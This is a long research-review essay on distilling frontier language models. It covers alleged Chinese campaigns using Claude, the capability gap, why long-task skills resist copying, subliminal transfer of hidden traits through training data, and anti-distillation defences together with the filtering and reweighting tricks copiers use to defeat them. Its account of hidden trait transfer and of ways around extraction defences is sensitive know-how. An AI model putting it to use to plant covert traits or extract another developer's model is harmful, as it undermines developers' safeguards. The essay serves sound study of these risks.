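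This is a good argument that Chinese progress would continue without Claude, but a less convincing one that progress would hardly slow down, because the accused companies also used Claude for reinforcement learning. The essay lists making practice environments varied and robust among the hardest problems in that stage. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop such environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks with solutions and tests. Neither use requires training on Claude's reasoning, so a narrow definition of distillation excludes them, though they may be some of the most valuable help the companies received.

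Kevin Xu, in the newsletter Interconnected, also thinks the motive is data. Xu points out that the three companies Anthropic named in February, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, are independent laboratories that struggle to get good training data. This explanation fits the first accusations well but the later ones less well, because the largest campaign is Alibaba's, and Alibaba is one of China's biggest technology companies. It has huge amounts of data from shopping and cloud computing, but perhaps little data on how experts work through long programming tasks.

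Lambert's view falls between Anthropic's and the essay's. He expects a large set of Claude's answers to help with post-training but not to replace a laboratory's own reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today*, he adds that the best open-weight models are now strong enough as teachers that laboratories don't need Claude or GPT. A laboratory that lost access to Claude could learn from Kimi or DeepSeek instead, and would lose only whatever advantage Claude has over them as a teacher. However, if Kimi itself learned from Claude, some of what the laboratory gained from Kimi would still have come from Anthropic.

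### What the gap between American and Chinese models can tell us

Chinese models remain fairly close to American ones, and people cite this both as proof that distillation works and as proof that Chinese laboratories don't need it. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models take to reach earlier scores of the closed ones, and found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. The same model's lag is twice as long on Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks. A commenter replying to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on that index when it came out on 23 October, exactly six months after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded that score.

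Benchmarks may also make the gap between Chinese and American models look smaller than it is. Epoch AI warns that distilled models are more likely to do well on particular tests and worse in general. On Kimi K3's published benchmarks, it seemed to have caught up with American models released 7 to 49 days earlier, but scaling01 cautions against taking that result at face value. Even Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, has suggested that the gap may be widening.

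A lag of about four months would be consistent with a laboratory depending on Claude, since it cannot collect a new model's answers until the model is on sale and then needs time to train on them. It would also be consistent with a laboratory doing all its own research with a tenth of the computing power. Epoch AI's preferred explanation for the steady gap is that the ratio of computing power has also stayed about the same.

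Computing power alone cannot explain how far each model trails the frontier. Raschka puts Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's model, although Amazon can afford far more chips than Moonshot. Moonshot may have better researchers or better data, and some of that data may have come from Claude. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

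A better test would be what happens when Chinese laboratories lose access to American models. That may be starting now. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to as much as nine months under the combined pressure of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. If it does, nobody will be able to tell from the gap alone which was responsible.

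tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want to know what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data and those that come from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, bought training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research, as well as distillation. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly has a significant effect and is comparatively easy to do something about.

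Their question makes the size of that effect matter more. Two Chinese laboratories could have identical scores today, but one that owes most of its progress to Claude will slow down soon after Anthropic stops releasing better models, while one that owes most of its progress to its own research will keep going and catch up.

### Measuring the gain

The accused companies are best placed to find out what they gained. One of them could train one copy of a model on Claude's answers and another copy on an open-weight model's answers, put both through the same reinforcement learning, and compare them on new tasks, including long ones.

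The result would be most useful expressed as time saved. Suppose the version trained with Claude's answers solves 60 per cent of the tasks after two weeks of reinforcement learning, and the version without them takes five weeks to reach the same score. Claude's answers would then have saved the company three weeks, however many of them it collected. If the second version never reaches 60 per cent, the answers gave the company an ability that the same training could not have produced without them. Measuring Claude's full contribution would also require a third version, trained without the environments and tests that Claude helped to write.

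No accused company has much reason to publish such a result, but Anthropic could provide part of the answer. It reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved student models' programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It could name those models and plot their scores against the number of exchanges. If the scores levelled off after 100,000 exchanges, most of Alibaba's 151 million would have added very little, and DeepSeek may have gained nearly as much from its first 150,000 as Alibaba did from all of its exchanges.

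## Does the way a model was trained make it harder to copy?

Ordinary training leaves some of a model's abilities harder to copy than others, and the difference has little to do with what they cost to produce. Copying broad factual knowledge takes very many of the teacher model's answers, and a student model trained only on its teacher's successes can go wrong partway through a long task. Skills from expensive reinforcement learning are easier to copy, because the teacher writes out its solutions.

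### Teachers that are too strong

If student models learned badly from much more capable teachers, a big enough lead would by itself protect a developer from copying. Researchers call the difference in ability between teacher and student a capacity gap.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured it by training students on teachers' full probabilities, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They score a model by its average loss per token on real text, so lower is better. Their formula predicts the student's loss, *L*ₛ, from the teacher's loss, *L*ₜ:

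*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *g* × (*A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*)^*γ*

*g* = *L*ₜ^(−*c*₀) × (1 + (*L*ₜ / (*d*₁*L*₀))^(1/*f*₁))^(−*c*₁*f*₁)

Here *N* is the student's number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and *L*₀ is the loss it would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The bracket in the first line shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The factor *g* reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher's loss falls. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. These invented numbers show how the two can combine:

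| Teacher's loss | Added by imperfect imitation | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 2.70 |
| 2.3 | 0.30 | 2.60 |
| 2.2 | 0.45 | 2.65 |

The student does best with the middle teacher. With a better teacher than that, the imitation error grows faster than the teacher improves. A larger student, or one with more training, can benefit from a better teacher before this happens. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 per cent. It always predicts that the student will do worse than its teacher, although in some of the experiments the student did better than its teacher.

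The same experiments show that, for a given amount of data or computing power, distillation beats ordinary training only if that amount is below a threshold, which rises with the size of the student. Given enough resources, ordinary training always catches up, because a student that learns from real text is not limited by its teacher's errors.

Running the teacher also takes computation. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. If running a 1-billion-parameter student on a token takes 1 unit, training it on that token takes 3, and getting an 8-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for the token takes another 8. The total is 11 units, against 3 for ordinary training. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training is the better choice if nobody has trained a teacher yet and only one student is needed. A copier is in the most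 favourable position because someone else has already trained the teacher.

This formula describes students trained from scratch on probabilities, whereas a copier usually fine-tunes an existing model on text. The evidence for text is more mixed. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) reports that the best student often comes from a relatively small teacher. Other researchers had found the same for written reasoning. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase reran one of those experiments in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) and added the students' scores from before distillation. In most cases distillation had made the students worse, so the original experiment had mostly compared how much different teachers harmed their students.

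They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and on 8 of those the smallest students tended to learn more from the weaker teacher. With two teachers of equal size, one of which wrote much longer reasoning, the smallest students tended to learn more from the weaker teacher on only 2 of 10 tasks. Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the capacity gap does not consistently dominate, and that a much stronger teacher is usually the better choice. Eight of 11 tasks is still a large share, though most of the results come from single runs on small tests. The stronger teachers helped mainly by solving more problems, which provided more correct examples for training.

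An owner can also narrow the capacity gap deliberately by retraining the teacher so that a particular student can follow its reasoning more easily, as Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *TeacherGRPO*. A copier cannot retrain someone else's model, but can pick a weaker teacher, leave out the hardest examples or train a larger student. A laboratory that can train a model as large as DeepSeek's R1 does not need a small student. Experiments provide good evidence for the capacity gap, but the gap mostly protects a model against people who want a small copy.

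### Facts and habits

Pretraining gives a model a huge number of separate facts. A copier has to collect them subject by subject, because an answer about the rivers of Peru teaches a student model nothing about Hungarian tax law. But a habit such as checking one's work appears in almost every reasoning trace, so 1,000 traces contain about 1,000 examples of it.

Knowing what to ask is as much of an obstacle to a copier as collecting enough answers. Suppose a teacher model can state 10 million facts that a student model cannot, and each answer contains 20 of them at random. Half a million answers would contain 10 million facts, but because of repeats they would cover only 63 per cent of the list. Covering 95 per cent would take 1.5 million answers. Real answers would cover less, because well-known facts come up more often and a copier cannot ask about a subject they have never heard of. The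 student may also need to be trained on each fact several times. Even so, 1.5 million is only 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

Experiments support the distinction between facts and habits. Gudibande and colleagues trained student models that learned facts only from targeted questions, while Muennighoff and colleagues improved a student model's reasoning with just 1,000 traces.

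The Apertus project, which builds fully open language models, shows what copying a model's general ability can involve. In *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) ran the project's 8-billion-parameter model over 1.7 trillion tokens of documents and saved the 256 highest probabilities at every token, which took up about 1.5 petabytes when compressed. They used this data to train three student models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The whole process took less than 12 per cent of the computation used to train the original model.

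The largest student averaged 61.5 on six tests, compared with 65.0 for the teacher. It nearly matched the teacher on everyday physical reasoning (78.2 versus 79.4) but scored well below it on school science questions (61.2 versus 71.7). Science questions probably depend more on stored facts, and a model half the size has less room to store them.

This is a cheap way for an owner to make smaller models. An outsider would find it very hard to repeat through an API, because chat services do not normally return probabilities for documents customers supply. The 1.7 trillion tokens also exceed even the generous estimate of 1.5 trillion for Alibaba's campaign. But a copier rarely needs to extract general knowledge, since open base models already have most of it. Only knowledge that the teacher has and open models lack, such as facts from licensed or private data, remains protected.

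### Finding a solution and reading it

Reinforcement learning is expensive because the model has to find good solutions by trial and error. If a problem takes four correct decisions in a row, with ten options each, a model that guesses at random succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. A failure reveals only that at least one decision was wrong, so the result of an attempt carries about 0.0015 bits of information on average. A written solution gives all four decisions at once, or 13.3 bits, so a copier who obtains one can skip the thousands of attempts the developer had to run.

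A real model guesses far better than this, and its training also improves habits that apply to many problems. But the difference in cost remains, because the developer still has to generate and check the failures as well as the successes.

A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by distillation outscored the same base model trained directly by reinforcement learning. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *Confucius3-Math* that the developers of Qwen3 also found that distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning for their small models.

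Wu and colleagues, who work for the Chinese education company NetEase Youdao, then showed how a copy can serve as a starting point for further training. They gave four models with 14 billion parameters a short run of reinforcement learning, and the one distilled from R1 improved the most. They continued training that model on school mathematics problems. The resulting model outperformed many much larger models on Chinese school mathematics, and the training cost $26,000. Wu and colleagues did not have to pay the far larger cost of developing R1 and the Qwen model on which the distilled model was built.

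Imitation alone may not take a copier much further than the teacher's own solutions. When on-policy distillation stalled in tests by Wang and colleagues, having the student write eight attempts per problem instead of one did not reliably help. Reinforcement learning was slower but kept improving the student.

All these results concern mathematics and other tasks with fairly short solutions and answers that a program can check. When a task takes hundreds of steps, a record of the teacher's success doesn't show what to do after a mistake.

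### Long tasks

One mistake can put the student in a situation that its training never covered, where it is likely to make more. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. For a task of *T* steps, on which the student departs from the teacher with an average probability of *e* per step,

extra cost of plain imitation ≤ *eT*²

The loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and *e* is measured in situations that the teacher reaches. The bound holds whatever happens after a mistake, so it covers the case where a single mistake ruins every remaining step.

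With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the bound is 10. The student makes an average of 0.1 mistakes on the teacher's path. In the worst case, all the risk falls on the first step, so the student has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong there and losing all 100 steps, and it loses 10 steps on average. If the risk is spread evenly over the task, it loses about 5 steps on average.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student attempts the task, and the teacher labels each situation it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The student then trains on all the labels collected so far and tries again. The bound for a student trained on its own path is

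extra cost with correction ≤ *ueT*

Now *e* is the error rate in situations that the student itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong step can add to the remaining cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. With *u* = 1, the bound for the same error rate and length is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. A typing error that the next test exposes might have a *u* close to 1. Deleting the only copy of a database could ruin every later step, which would make *u* as large as 100 and bring the bound back to 10. The comparison also assumes that the student can achieve an error rate of 0.001 in the messier situations it reaches on its own.

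Both figures are upper limits. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain imitation often does much better than *eT*² suggests. They analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which language models use, and a student that applies the same weights at every step. If the teacher always takes the same action in the same situation, the gap between the student's performance and the teacher's grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the whole task earns a single limited score, such as pass or fail, the guarantee need not get worse with length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitation worked no worse on longer tasks.

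Two of Foster and colleagues' conditions may not hold when a language model is copied. First, a model that samples its tokens can produce different outputs from the same input, and they show that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable for such teachers. Second, their main results assume that the student can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly, which is doubtful when the student is much smaller.

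The drift that the theory predicts appears in experiments with language models. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that students and teachers reached increasingly different situations as a task went on.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested a correction method on real programming problems. Either the teacher or the student, picked at random, acts at each turn, and the student acts more often as training proceeds. The student trains on what the teacher would do at every turn, including those where the student acts. On SWE-bench Verified, a student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3 per cent of the problems and one with 8 billion solved 29.8 per cent. The best rival method, on-policy distillation, reached 23.4 and 26.2 per cent, and plain imitation did worse. The improvement is useful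 but far smaller than the hundredfold difference between the two bounds.

This method needs only the teacher's text, so in principle it works with a closed model. A copier can therefore get corrections as well as demonstrations, but corrections take many more requests. With the 2,338 training problems that Li and colleagues used and, say, 50 turns each, one pass would take about 117,000 requests. Correction also requires access to the teacher throughout training, whereas saved transcripts remain usable after the copier loses access.

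The teacher's corrections can be wrong too. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that DAgger was designed for problems such as controlling a robot, where an expert can judge each situation by itself and is usually right. In a long programming task, the teacher may need the whole record to see which step caused the failure. The paper's method therefore has the teacher review the student's complete attempt and correct the first error, after which the student continues.

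The ability to complete long tasks probably has more natural resistance to copying than any other skill developers now sell. The amount of resistance is uncertain because the experiments used small student models and problems far shorter than a day's work.

### Reasoning that never appears as text

A model could do its intermediate reasoning inside the network and write only the result. Current models already do some of this, since each token comes from a long internal calculation. If a future model did nearly all its reasoning that way, even someone who could read everything it wrote would find almost no reasoning to copy.

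The student would then have to learn from answers alone, without the reusable steps in a trace. The copier could still use the answers to check the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning, but this would require the trial and error that copying a trace avoids.

DeepSeek, Muennighoff and colleagues, and Kajitsuka and colleagues all trained students on written reasoning, so we can't use their results to test this argument or estimate how much protection unwritten reasoning would give. If a model didn't write out its reasoning, its owner would also lose the ability to read it and find out why the model did something.

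### Students related to their teachers

Subliminal learning, in which hidden traits pass from a teacher model to a student model, can be much stronger when both start from the same base model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a fondness for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

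Their explanation relies on shared starting weights. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero. Its output on number sequences equals *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls equals *a*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *a* to 1, which also raises its output on number sequences to 1. Training a student with the same starting weights to match that output raises both of its weights to 0.5, so its preference for owls also rises to 0.5. In an unrelated model, the preference for owls might equal *a* − *b*, and the same training would leave it at zero.

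Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find some, using small models and numbers written by teachers that favoured a particular animal. Comparison students had teachers with no such bias. The table gives the share of students that ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median increase among that share.

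| Relation between teacher and student | Share of students | Median increase in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A preference can therefore pass between models without shared ancestry, but shared ancestry makes a very large difference when the student sees only text. It mattered much less when students trained on the teacher's probabilities. The preference then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90 per cent of the effect of using 20,000. This transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities include those for the animal's name. When Tang and colleagues left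 animal names out of one version of this training, the effect fell sharply.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it named them in up to 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training, and in about 13 per cent with no system prompt.

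Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all the weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. But their model had 160 million parameters, while Nief and colleagues used models of 4 and 7 billion. The effect may well be real but too fragile to matter in much ordinary fine-tuning.

Subliminal learning probably matters little to someone copying Claude or GPT, because outsiders cannot start from the same base model. It matters more to a company that fine-tunes an open model and sells access to the result, because a copier can download the same base model.

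A student that trains on a teacher's probabilities also seems to gain more skill when the two models are related. In Wang and colleagues' tests, on-policy distillation from a Qwen3 teacher raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student by 5.0 points, and that of a slightly smaller student from another family by 3.6. The relationship matters less when the student trains on written reasoning. R1's traces greatly improved both Qwen and Llama models, so keeping a base model private does little to protect reasoning that the finished model writes out.

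## Can answers be useful to users but useless for training?

Ordinary training gives a model only patchy protection against copying, so researchers have tried to add protection deliberately. Anti-distillation means changing a model or its outputs so that the outputs stay useful to customers but are poor training data for a student model. A successful method barely changes the teacher's accuracy but makes a student trained on the altered outputs much less accurate than one trained on normal outputs. Several methods achieve this with small models on school mathematics. They are much less effective against a copier who cleans up the outputs or keeps training afterwards, and most give customers worse explanations.

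An owner can intervene while training the teacher, while the teacher generates tokens, or after the answer is complete. Most of the experiments use the same teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and the same test, the GSM8K set of school math word problems.

### Training a teacher that teaches badly

In 2021 Haoyu Ma and colleagues trained image classifiers that they called nasty teachers. A nasty teacher names the right class about as often as a normal classifier, but it distorts the probabilities of the other classes and so spoils the soft targets. Apart from scaling factors, its training minimises

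loss = hard loss − *ω* × KL(nasty ‖ normal)

The hard loss keeps the network's top answer correct. The second term pushes its probabilities away from those of a normally trained network, and *ω* sets how strongly.

In the milk example, the normal teacher has logits of 6 for "fridge", 2 for "cupboard" and −2 for "piano". A nasty teacher might have 6, −2 and 4. "Fridge" is still its top answer, with a probability of 88 per cent, but a student that matches all three probabilities learns that the piano is the next best place for milk.

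In 2022 Surgan Jandial and colleagues distilled nasty teachers by transforming their probabilities before training on them, which recovered much of the lost learning. The defence does nothing against a copier who sees only the top answer, which is an ordinary hard label. It also causes visible errors in language models, because they sample their tokens. The nasty teacher in the example would write "piano" about once in eight answers, and its customers would notice.

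Pingzhi Li and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in 2025 with DOGe, short for defensive output generation. They retrain only the teacher's last layer. One part of the loss keeps the teacher good at its tasks, and another pushes its probabilities away from those of stand-in students. These are small models that the owner uses to guess how a copier's student will learn. The retraining changes the text the teacher produces, so it can affect even a copier who sees only that text.

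Later tests of DOGe disagree. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that it preserved the teacher's accuracy but barely hurt students. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 15.1 per cent instead of 15.7. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) found that DOGe hurt students more, but also made the teacher less accurate and caused it to produce long runs of repeated phrases. The two groups may have retrained their teachers to different degrees. An owner cannot adjust DOGe's strength without retraining. Hartman and colleagues left it out of their comparison because retraining a layer on a few benchmarks tends to make a model forget other things.

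### Choosing tokens that teach badly

Antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes how the teacher picks tokens without changing its weights. At most points in a solution, the teacher could reasonably write any of several tokens, some of which would help a student more than others. The method uses a stand-in student to estimate these effects and shifts the teacher's choices towards tokens that would make a student trained on them perform worse.

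Let *θ* be the stand-in's weights and *L*(*θ*) its loss on the task that the owner wants to protect, such as solving mathematics problems. Training the stand-in on a token *t* moves its weights a small distance *η* in the direction that makes *t* more probable. The task loss then changes by approximately

*η* ∇*L*(*θ*) · ∇ log *p*(*t* | *θ*)

If this is positive, learning the token makes the student worse. Computing a separate gradient for each of 100,000 possible tokens would be hopelessly slow. But the dot product is also the rate at which log *p*(*t* | *θ*) changes as the weights move in the direction ∇*L*(*θ*), which is the direction that makes the student worse at the task. The owner can therefore worsen a second copy of the stand-in by one small step, *ε*, and compare the two copies:

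*h*(*t*) = [log *p*(*t* | *θ* + *ε*∇*L*(*θ*)) − log *p*(*t* | *θ*)] / *ε*

Running each copy once gives *h* for every token in the vocabulary. The teacher adds it to its own logits, multiplied by a strength *λ*, and then applies softmax as usual:

*z*′(*t*) = *z*(*t*) + *λh*(*t*)

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approximates the owner's best strategy against a fixed student when the KL divergence between the altered and normal outputs is capped.

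Suppose the teacher is working out 17 × 6 and has written "First,". The next token could be "10", which starts the useful split into 10 × 6 and 7 × 6; "17", which only restates the problem; or "fibre", which is nonsense. The teacher's logits for these are 5, 4 and 0, and *ε* is 0.1.

| Next token | Stand-in | Worsened stand-in | *h* | Teacher, *λ* = 0 | Teacher, *λ* = 0.5 | Teacher, *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
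| 10 | 0.500 | 0.450 | −1.05 | 72.7% | 49.7% | 26.6% |
| 17 | 0.480 | 0.526 | 0.92 | 26.8% | 48.9% | 70.2% |
| fibre | 0.020 | 0.024 | 1.82 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% |

The worsened stand-in assigns "10" a lower probability, so *h* is negative and the teacher produces "10" less often. Raising the strength suppresses the useful step further, but it also makes nonsense over six times as likely. If every token had a 3.2 per cent chance of being nonsense, a 300-token explanation would contain about ten nonsense tokens.

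Allouah and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 87 to 82 per cent and that of a 3-billion-parameter Llama student from 57 to 34 per cent. Li and colleagues tested a stronger version, which lowered the teacher's accuracy from 91 to 72 per cent and that of the same kind of student from 66 to 28 per cent.

It is unclear how much the defence reduces the teacher's accuracy. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teacher kept at least 70 per cent accuracy on GSM8K at strengths up to 0.107. Hartman and colleagues measured 26.5 per cent for the same teacher at a strength of 0.11. The results probably differ because the two groups generated and scored answers differently, but an owner could not choose a safe setting from the published figures.

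The stand-ins also have to run alongside the teacher, which made it 2.9 times slower in the GSM8K test by Allouah and colleagues. They propose a cheaper rule that needs only one stand-in and no gradients:

*z*′(*t*) = (1 − *γ*) log *p*(*t* | teacher) + *γ* log *p*(*t* | stand-in)

This makes the teacher less likely to write anything a weaker model would not have written. With *γ* at 0.65, generation took 1.6 times as long as normal, the teacher again scored 82 per cent, and the student scored 39 per cent.

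### Visible damage and a proposed remedy

Accuracy figures don't measure all of the damage. In October 2026, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues showed in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* that antidistillation sampling can leave obvious artefacts. Some explanations switched into another language partway through an English problem, or contained meaningless fragments, and still ended with the right answer. Hartman and colleagues found an average of about 600 repeated tokens per trace and classed about 59 per cent of the text as meaningless.

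Dao and colleagues propose training a small adapter that adds a correction to the teacher's logits. The method uses a slightly worsened stand-in to find where imitation is fragile. The adapter shifts the teacher's probabilities there, but only among tokens that are already fairly likely. Other terms in the loss keep the output close to the teacher's normal predictions. When the two aims conflict, training gives more weight to anti-distillation so that the terms protecting fluency cannot cancel it. After training, the owner can discard the stand-in and adjust the correction's strength without retraining.

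The adapter took 31.5 seconds to generate a batch of answers, compared with 89.2 seconds for antidistillation sampling and 25.8 for the unprotected teacher. An automatic judge also rated its text more fluent on GSM8K. But it gave only slightly more protection than antidistillation sampling. With the teacher at 79 to 80 per cent accuracy, the student scored 47.7 per cent with the adapter and 50.8 with antidistillation sampling.

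Fluent reasoning can still be wrong. In a blind check, Dao and colleagues judged the reasoning strictly valid in 36 of 50 traces from the adapter and 31 of 50 from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be chance. The check included no traces from the unprotected teacher, so the adapter may not have caused all the faults in its other 14 traces.

### Editing the reasoning afterwards

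An owner can preserve the teacher's accuracy by letting it solve the problem normally and then changing only its reasoning. Ma and colleagues had another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rewrite each trace. A third model proposed several instructions for the rewriting, and the researchers trained stand-in students on the results and kept the instruction that reduced the students' performance most. That instruction asks for obscure, formal and densely technical vocabulary that a non-specialist would struggle to follow. One student's accuracy fell by 61.3 percentage points.

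The teacher's score rose because the much larger rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A frontier developer has no stronger model to rewrite its best model's answers. But the method still worked when gpt-oss-120b rewrote its own answers. Its score stayed at about 93 per cent, while a Llama student's fell from 54.5 to 19.9 per cent.

Difficult vocabulary alone does not explain the effect. When Ma and colleagues had the teacher write in that style from the start, students scored within three points of those trained on normal traces. Rewriting probably hurts the student because a model working from a finished solution can leave out steps that a teacher has to write down while solving the problem.

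Li and colleagues deliberately leave steps out of the reasoning trace. A small model reduces the trace to a skeleton, which lists the main steps and the earlier steps each depends on. A program merges neighbouring steps, and the teacher turns the result back into dense prose without the intermediate details. The idea comes from cognitive load theory, which educators use to make lessons easier to learn from and which Li and colleagues apply in reverse. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, training on the bare skeletons lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 74.2 to 48.3 per cent. Turning the skeletons into dense prose lowered it to 29.0 per cent, and merging steps first lowered it to 11.2 per cent.

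The table compares methods on GSM8K with the same teacher and the same Qwen student.

| Method | Tested by | Teacher, normal | Teacher, protected | Student of normal traces | Student of altered traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOGe | Li and colleagues | 90.7 | 91.8 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
| Antidistillation sampling | Li and colleagues | 90.7 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 38.9 |
| Trace rewriting | Ma and colleagues | 88.8 | 91.6 | 74.9 | 13.6 |
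| Skeleton editing | Li and colleagues | 90.7 | 90.7 | 74.2 | 11.2 |

A gentler edit is meant to keep everything a human reader needs. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) remove remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and move each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that supports it. People often read mathematics in that order, with a lemma before its proof. A language model that learns to write in that order has to state each conclusion before working it out.

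They removed the remarks because of how training works. The squared size of the correction that one token makes to the student's logits is

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ² + 1 − 2*p*

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the token that actually came next. If only two tokens are possible, this is 0.0002 when the student gave the right one 99 per cent, and 1.62 when it gave it 10 per cent. Surprising tokens therefore dominate training, and remarks like "Wait" stay surprising throughout. They say little about the problem, but they probably teach the student when to stop and check. In the s1 experiment, adding that same word to a student's reasoning raised its score.

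This method, called PART, lowered the score of a 14-billion-parameter student on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam from 43.8 to 25.8 per cent, and that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 54.2 to 46.9. More data did not make up for the editing. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 114,000 edited traces averaged 43.6 per cent on four tests, while the same model trained on 17,000 normal traces averaged 49.9. A 1.5-billion-parameter model does the editing, adding about 4 per cent to the computation of a large reasoning model such as R1.

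Hartman and colleagues delete whole sentences from the reasoning trace. They look for "thought anchors", the sentences that later parts of the trace attend to most, and first remove those that express doubt, make a plan or check earlier work. Most calculations and the final answer remain. The more sentences they deleted, the worse students did. An automatic judge scored normal MATH traces 4.62 for quality, traces with up to 5 deletions 4.34, and traces with up to 30 deletions 2.56. On the shorter GSM8K solutions, 30 deletions lowered the score from 4.89 to 1.06 and left so little text that the owner might as well have withheld the reasoning.

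### What happens when the copier adapts

Most of these results assume a passive copier, who asks each question once, trains on the answers and then stops. Real copiers look at their data and test their models. Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether a defence works without specifying how many questions the copier has, how many requests they can send and what the API lets them do. They began with the weakest copier, the one antidistillation sampling was designed to stop, and found that deleting repeated passages from the traces before training was enough to raise the student's accuracy significantly.

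Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to traces that seemed to help it and less to the rest. On GSM8K, this raised the score of a student whose teacher used antidistillation sampling from 34 to 52 per cent, close to the 57 per cent it would have reached with normal traces. The defence then lowered the student's score by only about 5 points, roughly as much as it lowered the teacher's. With the rule that needs less computation, the student's score rose from 39 to 49. On MATH it rose from 9 to 13 with either defence, compared with 15 for normal traces. A copier who also rewrote traces or sent new requests could presumably recover more.

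The adapter that avoids visible artefacts is also vulnerable to filtering. Dao and colleagues had the copier discard the 20 per cent of traces that were most unusual by the standards of the student's base model. At the adapter's strongest setting, which lowered the teacher's accuracy to 65 per cent, filtering raised the student's score from 34.2 to 44.6. At a mild setting, with the teacher at about 90 per cent, filtering raised it only from 55.5 to 56.4, but the defence had harmed the student less to begin with.

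Edited traces held up better in the few tests so far. Ma and colleagues automatically paraphrased their rewritten traces and, separately, used a training method that emphasises the most informative steps. Both made the student worse. Hartman and colleagues had the copier ask each question four times and keep the longest answer, but this did not get around their deletions. Paraphrasing cannot restore a missing step, but a capable model could work out the solution afresh and check it against the teacher's answer. Ma and colleagues did not test this. The results from Li and colleagues and from Ding and colleagues are for passive students, which train on the traces as given.

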